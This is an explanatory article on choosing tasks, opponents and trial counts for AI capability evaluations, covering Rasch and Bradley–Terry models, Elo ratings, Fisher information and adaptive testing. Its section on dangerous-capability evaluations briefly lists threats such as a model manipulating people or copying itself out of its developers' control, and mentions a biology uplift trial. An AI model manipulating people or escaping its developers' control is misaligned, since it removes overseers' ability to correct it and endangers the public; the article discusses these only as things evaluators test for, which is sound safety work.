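# How to choose opponents, tasks and match lengths when testing what AI can do

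## Ability and difficulty on a common scale

Capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model tasks, or match it against opponents, and record how often it succeeds. Each attempt at a task or game against an opponent is a trial. On a multiple-choice test, a trial is a single question, and an evaluator can run thousands. On other tests, a trial is a long piece of work. PaperBench, for example, requires an AI agent to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through PaperBench's 20 papers at about $9,500. Running every paper eight times to see how much the results vary would cost more than $75,000. Human baselines are also expensive. Lee (2026) calculated in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that paying one programmer to complete a 160-hour task would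 cost at least $8,000.

An evaluator may be able to run only ten or thirty trials, and must decide which tasks to set, which people or systems to compare the model with (its comparators), and how many trials to run on each (the match length). The evaluator learns very little from ten trials on tasks that the model always passes or always fails. Choosing well requires a way to predict the chance of success before a trial and a way to combine results from easy and hard tasks into one estimate. Educational testing and competitive chess each produced a statistical model that does both, and the two models have the same form.

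### Why pass rates do not compare

The simplest summary of a test is the pass rate, the share of trials that succeed. It depends on both the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the tasks. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. When Humanity's Last Exam was released early that year, the best model scored 13.4% on it. Humanity's Last Exam is plainly harder, but, as Lee noted, it is difficult to say by how much.

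*Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) gives a small example of how accuracy can mislead when test items differ in difficulty. The researchers asked about a thousand people to label each of two sets of sentence pairs, one easier and one harder, and then scored a neural network against those people. On pairs of contradictory sentences, the network's accuracy fell from 87.9% on the easier set to 78.9% on the harder one. Its estimated ability, which takes difficulty into account, was 1.54 standard deviations above the average person on the easier set and 1.78 on the harder one. On another group of pairs, the network was 96.5% accurate but only at the 45th percentile of people, because nearly everyone found those pairs easy.

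A benchmark (a standard test set) averages a model's performance over whatever difficulties its questions have. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated those difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks. In ten of them, the questions' difficulties would have to shift by an average of at least a tenth of the full range to be evenly spread. Two models can tie on a benchmark of mostly easy questions and still differ widely on hard ones. Sun and colleagues also proved that if a model improves only within a stretch of difficulty where the benchmark has no questions, its score can stay the same, however many times the evaluator repeats each question.

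Adjusting for difficulty matters little when every model takes the same complete test. Truong, Tu and colleagues, in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, found that average scores and difficulty-adjusted abilities rank models identically under those conditions, with a correlation of 0.99 on one dataset. Problems arise when models take different tasks. A small budget almost inevitably produces sparse results. In simulations, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that simple averages can go badly wrong when results are sparse and tasks vary in difficulty, and that each condition makes the other more harmful.

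### The Rasch and two-parameter models

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and tasks' difficulties together, from a table of who passed what. The simplest is the Rasch model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, exp(0) is 1 and the chance of success is one half, so a task's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance. A test-taker one unit above the task passes 73% of the time, two units above 88%, three units above 95%. Below the task the figures mirror these: 27%, 12% and 5%. The same formula can be turned round:

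ability − difficulty = ln(P / (1 − P))

The quantity in brackets is the odds of success, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding five to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Whoever builds the scale therefore has to choose its zero point. *AUDITA* (2026), an audio question-answering test that places people and AI models on one scale, gives the example of setting the mean ability to zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark.

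In the Rasch model the chance of success rises equally steeply on every task. The two-parameter model drops that assumption and gives each task a discrimination, which controls the steepness:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose one test-taker is a unit below a task's difficulty and another is a unit above. If the task's discrimination is 2, their chances of success are 12% and 88%, and a single trial separates them fairly well. If it is 0.5, their chances are 38% and 62%, and a single trial separates them much less reliably. A very low discrimination often points to a fault in the task. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many such questions had the wrong answer marked as correct. A third parameter can allow for guessing, which matters much more on multiple-choice tests than on long open-ended tasks.

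Evaluators usually calibrate the tasks first, using earlier results from other test-takers to estimate each task's difficulty and discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated their questions on the results of 102 language models. The evaluator then holds the task values fixed and finds the ability that best explains a new model's results. In the Rasch model, this is the ability at which the expected number of successes equals the number observed. In the two-parameter model, each success counts in proportion to the task's discrimination.

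Calibration works poorly for tasks that almost nobody passes, because results near 0% show that a task is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues, who treated whole benchmarks as tasks, thought they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, for which few models had good scores. The Rasch model predicts well when results are plentiful. Truong and colleagues fitted it to 183 language models and more than 78,000 questions. For pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer held back from the fit, it predicted a higher chance of success for the correct one about 83% of the time.

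An ability score is an estimate that depends on the formula used to calculate it. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns that readers can easily confuse such a score with plain accuracy when evaluators don't state the theory behind it.

### Opponents as tasks

The Bradley–Terry model describes contests between two players. Each player has a positive strength, and

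P(i beats j) = strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j)

A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. Now write each strength as exp(ability) and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of i:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability of i − ability of j)))

The Bradley-Terry formula is the Rasch formula with the opponent's ability in place of the task's difficulty. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) describe comparing i with j as setting i a test whose difficulty equals the strength of j. An evaluator can therefore treat a game against an opponent and an attempt at a task as the same kind of evidence, and use a method for choosing tasks to choose opponents too.

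Hamilton and colleagues also give a second way to connect the two models, which David Andrich noted in 1978. When two test-takers, i and j, attempt the same task and exactly one passes, the odds that it was i are exp(ability of i − difficulty) divided by exp(ability of j − difficulty), so the difficulty cancels. If an AI model is one unit stronger than a person, it will be the one that passes in 73% of the cases where only one of them does, whether the tasks are easy or hard. An evaluator can therefore compare the two on tasks of unknown difficulty, but learns nothing from tasks that both pass or both fail.

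Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If F beats G in two games out of three, and G beats H in two out of three, the odds are 2 to 1 at each step, so F should beat H at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time, even if they have never met. All the ratings are finite only if, however the players are divided into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. A model that wins all its games therefore has no finite rating, and neither does a task that every test-taker fails.

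Real results sometimes run in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, and then no single number per player can fit them.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, best known from chess, express the same model in different units. A player's expected score against an opponent, counting a draw as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating gap / 400))

The Elo formula uses powers of 10 where the Rasch model uses the exponential function, and it divides the rating difference by 400. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Inclusion Arena* that the two formulas are identical once their scale factors match. One unit of ability on the Rasch scale equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. *JudgeArena* (2026) uses this conversion to rate language models.

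| Gap in units | Gap in Elo points | Expected score of the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.58 | 100 | 64% |
| 1 | 174 | 73% |
| 1.15 | 200 | 76% |
| 2 | 347 | 88% |
| 2.30 | 400 | 91% |

The zero point is as arbitrary here as in the Rasch model. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which rates chatbots from 1,795,852 head-to-head votes, gives one version of GPT-4 a rating of 1000 and rates the others relative to it.

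Elo is also the name of a procedure for updating ratings. After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed factor times the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a factor of 20, a win over an equal opponent adds 10 points. The procedure is useful to a chess federation that receives results continuously, but the ratings depend on the order of the games. Wang and colleagues point out that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once gives the same ratings regardless of order. An evaluator with thirty results and no need for live updates has little reason to use another method.

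### A worked example

Chess is a useful example because both players and puzzles have Elo ratings, a parallel that Ho and colleagues draw for their own scale. Suppose a club player is rated 1500 Elo, and let that rating be zero units. An expert rated 1700 has an expected score of 76% against the club player, which places the expert 1.15 units higher. If people of the club player's strength solve an easy puzzle 73% of the time, the puzzle is one unit below the club player. If people of the expert's strength solve a hard puzzle 27% of the time, that puzzle is one unit above the expert.

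A new AI model plays five games against the expert and attempts five puzzles as difficult as the hard one, succeeding in six of the ten trials. Its estimated ability is 2.08 units, because a model with that ability would on average win 72% of the games and solve 48% of the puzzles, giving 3.6 + 2.4 = 6 successes.

| | Units | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzle | −1.00 | 1326 |
| Club player | 0.00 | 1500 |
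| Expert | 1.15 | 1700 |
| AI model | 2.08 | 1862 |
| Hard puzzle | 2.15 | 1874 |

A Wright map is a chart that shows ability and difficulty on a common scale. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), it also shows whether the tasks cover the full range of ability or cluster in one part of it.

Suppose a second model also succeeds in six out of ten trials, but its trials are five games against the club player and five attempts at the easy puzzle. Its estimated ability is −0.07 units, or 1488 Elo. Both models have a pass rate of 60%, but the first is rated 374 points higher and would have an expected score of about 90% against the second. The table also gives the first model an 89% expected score against the club player, whom it has never played. All these figures have a wide margin of error because each model had only ten trials.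 The margin depends on the Fisher information of the trials, which measures how much each trial is expected to narrow the estimate.

### Where the models came from

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced a statistical treatment of paired comparisons in 1927. A year later the logician Ernst Zermelo, working on chess, published what is now called the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it independently in 1952. Thurstone's model uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar results in practice. The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised the rating system that official chess rankings have used since the 1960s, according to *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017).

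Item response theory developed separately, for testing people. Hofmann and colleagues credit the two-parameter model to Frederic Lord in 1952 and Allan Birnbaum in 1968. Georg Rasch published the one-parameter model in 1960.

Item response theory and paired comparison both reached AI evaluation fairly late. In 2016 Lalor and colleagues believed they were the first to bring item response theory to language processing. Paired comparison became prominent with Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer. It opened in May 2023 and had collected more than three million votes by 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The platform's own paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), included a method for choosing which models to pair. Truong and colleagues have since built the Rasch model into HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework. Ho and colleagues,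 at the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used 1,324 published and in-house scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The evaluation organisation METR popularised a different approach, which measures a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, have the most at stake and are among the hardest to repeat. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguished them from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully. Their list of dangerous capabilities includes breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, helping to build weapons and copying itself out of its developers' control. They were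 concerned with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause such harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned, so the classification depends heavily on the estimate of the model's ability.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three principal methods of testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse: automated assessments, red-teaming by experts, and uplift trials. In red-teaming, specialists play an adversary and probe the model for weaknesses, so the number of trials depends on how much of their time the evaluator can get. An uplift trial compares people who have AI help with people who have no AI help or a weaker model.

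*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a large uplift trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five laboratory tasks that together model a way of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. According to METR's post on the lessons of the experiment (2026), it cost $1.9 million, or roughly $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Most of the cost was fixed, so testing one more model on participants already recruited would have added little to it. The post's author, who helped run the experiment, gives the personal view that skilled staff are a tighter constraint than money. Time is also short, because AI companies typically have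 a few days to a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release. Developers launched four new frontier models during the experiment.

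## How much a single trial tells

The AI model in the chess example got its rating of 1862 from ten trials. To find how far off that rating could be, an evaluator adds up the Fisher information of the trials. The evaluator can also compare possible tests before paying for one, by calculating the same sum from predicted chances of success.

### Fisher information

Suppose an AI has a chance p of passing a task with discrimination a. In the two-parameter model, a success pushes the estimate of the AI's ability up by a(1 − p) and a failure pushes it down by ap. (These are the derivatives, with respect to ability, of ln p and ln(1 − p), the log-likelihoods of the two results.) If p is 0.99 and a is 1, a success pushes the estimate up by only 0.01, while a failure pushes it down by 0.99 but happens on average once in a hundred trials.

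Fisher information is the average of the squared push:

information = p × a²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × a²p² = a²p(1 − p)

The information from independent trials adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one over the square root of the total. For the model rated 1862, the ten trials total 2.26, so the standard error is 0.66 units, or about 115 Elo points. Even if the difficulty of every puzzle is known exactly, a 95% interval runs from roughly 1640 to 2090.

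The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so with a discrimination of 1, the information from one trial is at most 0.25.

| Gap in Elo points | Stronger side's chance | Information | Share of an even game | Games that equal 100 even games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100% | 100 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.230 | 92% | 109 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.183 | 73% | 137 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 33% | 303 |
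| 600 | 97% | 0.030 | 12% | 841 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.010 | 4% | 2,550 |

After n games between evenly matched players, the standard error of the estimated rating difference is 2/√n log-odds units, or about 110 Elo points after 10 games, 35 after 100 and 11 after 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many games.

The formula squares discrimination, so if the model has an even chance of passing, a task with a discrimination of 2 gives four times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1. This advantage holds only when the model's ability is close to the task's difficulty. If its ability is two units above or below the difficulty, the task with a discrimination of 2 gives less information (0.07) than the other (0.10).

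### The 50% rule in practice

The usual advice is therefore to choose tasks the model should pass about half the time. Kim, Ahn and Min (2025), in *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing*, proved that always asking the question with the most Fisher information is optimal in the long run, both for a fixed number of questions and for a fixed level of confidence. Their proof assumes the evaluator knows the shape of the success curve and can find a question of any difficulty in the range.

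A task with a 30% or 70% chance of success still gives 84% of the maximum information, and the information falls to half only at about 15% and 85%. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested a simple way to choose informative tasks on eight agent benchmarks, which was to run new agents only on tasks that 30–70% of earlier attempts had passed. On seven of the benchmarks, this cut the number of tasks by 44–70%. The agents' ranking on the chosen tasks had an average correlation of 0.91 with their ranking on the full benchmark, compared with 0.82 for the same number of random tasks and 0.64 for the hardest ones. The easiest tasks did nearly as well, at 0.89, largely because the easiest tasks on benchmarks full of hard tasks are of medium difficulty. The eighth benchmark, SciCode, had only four tasks out of 65 in the 30–70% range.

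A task that one model passes half the time may be much too easy or too hard for another. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of defensive computer-security work, includes a Rasch model of eleven AI agents, which predicts that the top group of agents will pass the task of median difficulty 77% of the time and the bottom group 42%. A task that the top group passed half the time would therefore be 1.2 units harder than the median on the Rasch scale, and the bottom group would pass it only 18% of the time. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a language model improving during training and found that the most informative questions changed drastically. Ndzomga warns that a set of tasks chosen from older agents' pass rates can become obsolete after a sudden jump in capability.

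The rule is also meant for measuring a model's ability. Predicting its score on a full benchmark requires tasks that represent the benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) cautions that the pass rate on the most informative questions may not be close to the pass rate on all of them. According to *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026), choosing tasks purely by information tends to select ones that are too hard and too alike, and makes the predicted score less accurate. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, a method inspired by item response theory missed the full score by an average of 8.1 percentage points when it used 32 tasks, compared with 5.1 for random tasks spread across the levels of difficulty. The method was calibrated on only eight agents, so poor estimates of difficulty may explain some of that gap.

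### Guessing and faulty tasks

On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing still passes a quarter of the time. A model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest passes half the time, and a third of its successes are lucky guesses. The success curve then needs a floor, c:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, fitted curves of this kind to five benchmarks. The information in a trial now comes from a more general formula, in which the slope is the rate at which p rises with ability:

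information = slope² / (p(1 − p))

With a floor of 25% and a discrimination of 1, the most informative question is one the model passes 68% of the time. Its Fisher information is 0.155, compared with 0.111 for a question passed half the time. Choosing questions that are too hard is much worse than choosing ones that are too easy, since a question passed 30% of the time gives 0.010 and one passed 90% of the time gives 0.083.

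Open-ended tasks can have a floor too, if the grader accepts wrong answers. Ndzomga cites a finding that seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks either give credit for incorrect work or can be passed by a trivial agent that lacks the skill. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* also allows for a ceiling, on tasks that even a perfect agent would sometimes fail because of the task itself or the software that runs it. If the ceiling is 90%, the most informative task is one that the model passes 41% of the time.

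### Draws

A draw between equal players gives no reason to rate either one higher. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) describes Davidson's model, which adds draws to the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, a game between equal players gives (1 − draw rate)/4 units of information. If 90% of games end in draws, each game gives 0.025 units, a tenth of what it would give without draws.

Chess programs now draw so often that their developers start them from positions that favour one side, playing each position twice with sides swapped. Laskos, in *Properties of unbalanced openings using Bayeselo model*, calculated that uneven positions give more information once the draw rate from even positions exceeds two-thirds. Measurements quoted in *Type I error for p-value stopping* are consistent with that threshold. Two identical versions of the chess program Stockfish drew 67% of their games from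 balanced positions and 53.5% from unbalanced ones. Under Davidson's model, these rates give 0.083 and 0.079 units of information per game, which are nearly equal. If even positions produced draws 90% of the time, the best uneven positions would give about two and a half times as much information. Laskos estimated a factor of four for top-level matches.

An opening can be too unbalanced to show which player is stronger. In the forum discussion *Drawkiller Openings Project*, Dann Corbit pointed out that if White wins from a position whoever is playing, every pair of games ends 1–1 and the two players look equal. In the best unbalanced openings, one side plays for a win and the other for a draw.

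Researchers disagree about how to count draws. Suppose one player wins 6 games, loses 4 and draws 90. Davidson's model estimates the gap in skill from the ratio of wins to losses alone, which gives 70 Elo points. Counting each draw as half a win gives a score of 51% and a gap of 7 points. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* argues that the number of draws should affect the estimated gap.

### When the slope is unknown

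Trials with even odds are best for finding a model's ability when the discrimination is known. They give no information about the discrimination itself, because a steep curve and a shallow one both pass through 50% at the same point. To estimate both, the evaluator needs tasks of at least two difficulties.

Moving the two difficulties apart makes the slope easier to estimate but lowers the information each trial gives about ability. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) shows that the best balance is to put half the trials where the chance of success is 17.6% and half where it is 82.4%. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) sums this up as "bracket the steep part of the curve". With 100 trials and a discrimination of 1, the standard error of the ability estimate is then about 46 Elo points instead of 35.

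To find those two points, the evaluator needs a rough idea of the slope. Atkinson and Woods calculated how many more trials a wrong guess requires. An evaluator who assumes a slope four times too shallow sets the points so far apart that nearly every result is predictable, and needs about 17 times as many trials for the same precision. Assuming a slope four times too steep requires only 2.4 times as many. An evaluator who is unsure of the slope should therefore set the points closer together.

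The best success rates to test at also depend on the shape of the success curve. Karvanen et al., in *Experimental Designs for Binary Data in Switching Measurements on Superconducting Josephson Junctions*, planned physics experiments with an asymmetrical curve, and their best two points were at 23% and 93%.

### When the evaluator does not know which task is even

The 50% rule requires a reasonable guess at the ability the test is meant to measure. For a new model, that guess may be very rough. Before the model attempts any tasks, an evaluator can express the guess as a prior, a probability distribution over the model's possible abilities.

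Suppose a new model is equally likely to be near 1100 Elo or near 1900, and the evaluator must fix ten trials in advance.

| Plan | Standard error if the model is at 1100 | Standard error if it is at 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks at 1100 | 110 | 555 |
| Ten tasks at 1500 | 191 | 191 |
| Five at 1100 and five at 1900 | 152 | 152 |

Splitting the tasks between the two levels is better than putting them all in the middle, although half of the trials will yield almost no information. Putting every task at one level is better still if that guess is right, but very bad if it is wrong. Atkinson and Woods note that the best plan tends to use more distinct levels as the prior widens. Planners sometimes optimise for the worst case instead, but this can devote many trials to extreme abilities the model is very unlikely to have.

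*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) uses a related calculation to choose tasks one at a time. For each task, it averages the information over all the abilities that are still plausible, instead of using a single best guess. Choosing each task after seeing the last result removes much of the problem, because the first few results show which tasks have roughly even odds of success.

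### Information per unit of cost

Trials usually differ in price and length, so a limited budget should go to the tasks that give the most information per dollar or per hour. For example, suppose a model passes a one-hour task 90% of the time and an eight-hour task half the time, and both tasks have a discrimination of 1. Under a two-parameter logistic model, one trial of the eight-hour task gives more information (0.25 versus 0.09), but the one-hour task gives about three times as much per hour.

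| | One-hour task | Eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Information per trial | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Information per hour | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Trials in 40 hours | 40 | 5 |
| Standard error after 40 hours | 92 Elo points | 155 Elo points |

The easy task wins by a factor of nearly three. It would still win if the model passed it 96% of the time.

Some systems already weigh information against cost. *The Curious Language Model* (2025) describes a system that decides what to find out next, such as which question to ask a patient, by comparing the expected gain in information with the cost. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for comparing versions of a coding agent, ranks tasks by how informative they are when run once, then works out which fit the budget. The cost of a task also depends on the model. In Ndzomga's data, one task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, cost from $0.08 to $32.

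The argument for the short, easy task depends on the success curve being accurate far from its middle, where evaluators have the least evidence. Suppose 5% of trials fail because of faults in the testing software, whatever the model does. An easy task with an observed pass rate of 90% then gives only 0.025 units of information per hour, less than the 0.028 from an eight-hour task with an observed pass rate of 50%. Without the faults, the easy task would give more.

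An evaluator who doesn't know about the faults will also misestimate the model's ability. If faults lower a model's pass rate on easy tasks from 99% to 94%, the Rasch formula puts its ability about 320 Elo points too low. More trials make the evaluator more confident in that estimate without correcting it. Assuming the wrong discrimination also biases the estimate. If the true value is 0.7 and the evaluator assumes 1, a pass rate of 90% leads to an estimate 164 points too low. The same mistake has no effect at a pass rate of 50%, because ability equals difficulty there whatever the discrimination. This matters in practice for long-horizon AI agents, because a large number of short tasks can distort the whole fitted curve.

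Tasks with a success rate near 50% therefore have a benefit that Fisher information doesn't measure. A sensible compromise is to spend part of the budget on cheap tasks and enough on expensive tasks near 50% to check that both kinds give the same ability estimate.

### When every trial succeeds or every trial fails

A model that wins all ten of its games, or loses all ten, has no finite rating, because a more extreme ability always fits the results better. A related problem, called separation, can arise when the evaluator also estimates the slope of the curve relating task difficulty to the chance of success. If the model passes every task below some difficulty and fails every task above it, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step.

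A prior keeps the estimate finite. A normal prior with standard deviation s adds 1/s² to the total information. If s is one unit, the prior counts for as much as four even games, and if s is two units, for as much as one. The most probable ability is then the one at which

a × (successes − expected successes) = (ability − prior mean) / s²

Another remedy is the bias correction that Li and colleagues used for their reference estimates. When every game is against the same opponent, this is the same as adding half a win and half a loss. The table shows the results of each method for ten games against an opponent rated 1500, with the priors centred on 1500.

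| Method | Rating after 6 wins in 10 | Rating after 10 wins in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 1570 | none |
| Prior with s = 1 unit (174 Elo) | 1550 | 1784 |
| Prior with s = 2 units (347 Elo) | 1564 | 1960 |
| Bias correction | 1564 | 2029 |

The choice of method for estimating a rating hardly matters after six wins in ten games, but after ten wins it moves the rating by almost 250 points. The rating then mostly reflects the evaluator's assumptions, so a report of a perfect score should state which prior it used. Ten wins do support a lower bound, since a player less than about 180 points stronger than the opponent would win all ten games less than 5% of the time. Zero successes give an upper bound in the same way. To learn more after a perfect score, the evaluator has to find a stronger opponent.

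### Design criteria

When a test has to estimate several numbers at once, the information it gives about them forms a matrix, M, with a row and a column for each number. The inverse of M gives the variances of the estimates. Two test plans may each estimate a different number more precisely, so the evaluator needs a criterion that ranks whole plans.

**D-optimality** chooses the plan with the largest determinant:

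maximise det(M)

This criterion minimises the joint region of uncertainty around all the estimates, and the 18% and 82% rule comes from it. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* applied it to a working AI agent, treating the agent's ability as several separate skills. The method favours questions that the agent has a nearly even chance of getting right and that test the skills whose estimates are least certain.

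**c-optimality** minimises the variance of one chosen quantity:

minimise cᵀM⁻¹c

The vector c lists how much each number counts towards that quantity. For the difference between two models' abilities, c is (1, −1). Suppose an evaluator has 100 trials to divide between model A, whose only available tasks are 400 Elo points below its ability, and model B, whose tasks match its ability. D-optimality gives each model 50 trials. c-optimality gives A 64 and B 36, because A's trials are less informative and the estimate of its ability contributes more of the error. This lowers the standard error of the difference only slightly, from 99 Elo points to 95.

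**Expected information gain**, also called mutual information, starts from the prior:

gain = H(ability) − average of H(ability after the result)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The criterion is to choose the trial expected to reduce that spread most, which can lead to a different choice than Fisher information would. For the earlier example of a model that is either near 1100 or near 1900, a single task at 1500 is expected to yield 0.56 bits and a task at 1100 only 0.28, because success or failure on the middle task nearly settles which of the two levels is right. Fisher information measures how well a trial separates abilities that are already close together, so it favours tasks at 1100 or 1900. An evaluator who can choose tasks one by one would start in the middle and then move to whichever end the results support.

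Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019) report in *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* that mutual information performed best in earlier experiments on choosing which pairs to compare, with D-optimality a close second. Mutual information was too hard to compute in their setting, where each item had many features, but it is easy to compute with one ability and a few dozen tasks.

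## Choosing the next task from the results so far

An adaptive test starts with a task of medium difficulty, then moves to a harder one after a success and an easier one after a failure. Nursing and medical licensing exams already work this way, as Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

### The adaptive testing loop

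1. Calibrate a bank of tasks on the results of earlier test-takers, then hold each task's difficulty and discrimination fixed.
2. Choose a prior for the new model's ability.
3. Calculate the Fisher information, a²p(1 − p), of every unused task at the current estimate, and pick the task with the most.
4. Run that task and record the result.
5. Update the ability estimate and its standard error, using all the results so far.
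6. Go back to step 3, and stop when the budget runs out or the standard error falls below a limit set in advance.

Li and colleagues begin with the task whose difficulty is closest to zero, while Zheng and colleagues begin with a random one. Li and colleagues also pick at random from the five most informative tasks, so that the test doesn't rely too heavily on one type of question.

For a worked example, take a bank with one task at every tenth of a unit of difficulty, all with a discrimination of 2. The prior is a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It counts as one unit of information, so the standard error starts at 1. The first task has a difficulty of 0, and the model passes. The most probable ability is now the one at which

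2 × (1 − p) = ability

where p is the chance of passing that task. The solution is 0.52, which makes p 0.74. The task adds 4 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.77 units of information, so the standard error falls to 1/√1.77 = 0.75. The closest unused task has a difficulty of 0.5, so the evaluator runs that one next.

| Task | Difficulty | Result | Estimated ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.00 | 1.00 |
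| 1 | 0.0 | pass | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | pass | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.9 | fail | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.6 | pass | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.8 | fail | 0.65 | 0.42 |

Five tasks spread evenly from −2 to 2 would have left the standard error at 0.58, and reaching 0.42 would have taken about twelve tasks spread the same way. Five tasks at difficulty 0 would have given a standard error of 0.48, nearly as good as the adaptive test, because this model's ability turned out to be close to the middle of the prior.

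Adapting helps more when the model's ability is far from what the evaluator expected. If a stronger model had passed all five tasks, the evaluator would have given it tasks of difficulty 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, and the final estimate would have been 1.76. Five passes at difficulty 0 would have given an estimate of only 1.06, because the prior would have influenced it much more.

### Savings on short questions

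Li and colleagues built an adaptive test called ATLAS from the public results of more than 3,000 language models, and report that it needs up to 90% fewer questions. They calibrated the questions on nine-tenths of the models and tested the method on the rest. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, ATLAS used 41 of the 5,600 questions, and its ability estimates differed by an average of 0.157 units from those based on all the questions. The average difference was 0.240 units for 100 random questions and 0.198 for a fixed subset of 97 questions from an earlier project, tinyBenchmarks.

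The fixed subset predicted plain accuracy just as well, with an average error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for ATLAS and 2.4 for the random questions. Using 41 questions therefore shortens the whole benchmark by more than 99%, but shortens a good short test by only a little over half. Fixed subsets were less dependable, though. On the same benchmark, two from another project, metabench, had average errors of 5.0 and 11.5 points.

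Fluid Benchmarking, an adaptive method from Hofmann and colleagues, is for tracking a model during training. They tested it on 61 to 94 saved versions of each of six models, and checked how well a version's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that measures the same capability. With 100 random questions scored by plain accuracy, the prediction was off by an average of 16.9 places. Scoring random questions with item response theory reduced the error to 10.6 places, and choosing the questions adaptively reduced it to 8.7, so most of the improvement came from the scoring. A fixed metabench subset, averaging 143 questions per benchmark, did almost as well as an adaptive test of the same length (8.7 places against 8.6).

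Adaptive choice reduced noise much more. Results from the fixed metabench subset fluctuated more than three times as much between successive versions of a model as results from the adaptive test. The adaptive test also mostly avoided mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 per 100 MMLU questions, compared with 0.75 when the questions were chosen at random.

Truong and colleagues compared adaptive testing only with random selection. The adaptive test needed 53% fewer questions on average, and up to 86% fewer, to reach the same reliability. These figures come from 200 simulated test-takers whose answers followed the Rasch formula exactly, so they don't reflect any errors that arise when real models depart from the formula. The researchers also tried the method on a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, with questions about toxic comments. Over the first 200 questions, the adaptive estimate was considerably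 closer than the random one to the result from the full question bank.

All of these tests mark answers as right or wrong. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) extended adaptive testing to tasks with a continuous score, such as the quality of a summary or translation. They replaced the chance of success with an expected score, p, between 0 and 1, and assumed that the variance of the scores is proportional to p(1 − p), as it is for pass-or-fail results. The most informative task is then still the one with an expected score of one half.

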